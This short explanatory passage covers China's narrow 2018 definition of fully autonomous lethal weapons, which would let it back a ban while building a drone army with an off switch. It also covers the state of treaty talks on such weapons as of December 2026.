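China says it supports a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defines them very narrowly. Under its 2018 position paper, a weapon qualifies only if it works without human control throughout its mission, can't be stopped once started, kills regardless of the circumstances, and teaches itself abilities beyond what people expected. A drone army with an off switch wouldn't meet this definition, even if the drones chose all their own targets. China could therefore support the ban and still build such an army.

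The convention's group of experts had a mandate to prepare elements of a possible agreement for the review conference of November 2026. Under the convention's rules, a new protocol enters into force six months after 20 states accept it and binds only the states that accept it. Therefore, no treaty specifically on autonomous weapons is in force in December 2026. The ordinary laws of war still apply, including the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians, but they don't limit how many drones a state may own or how few people may command them.
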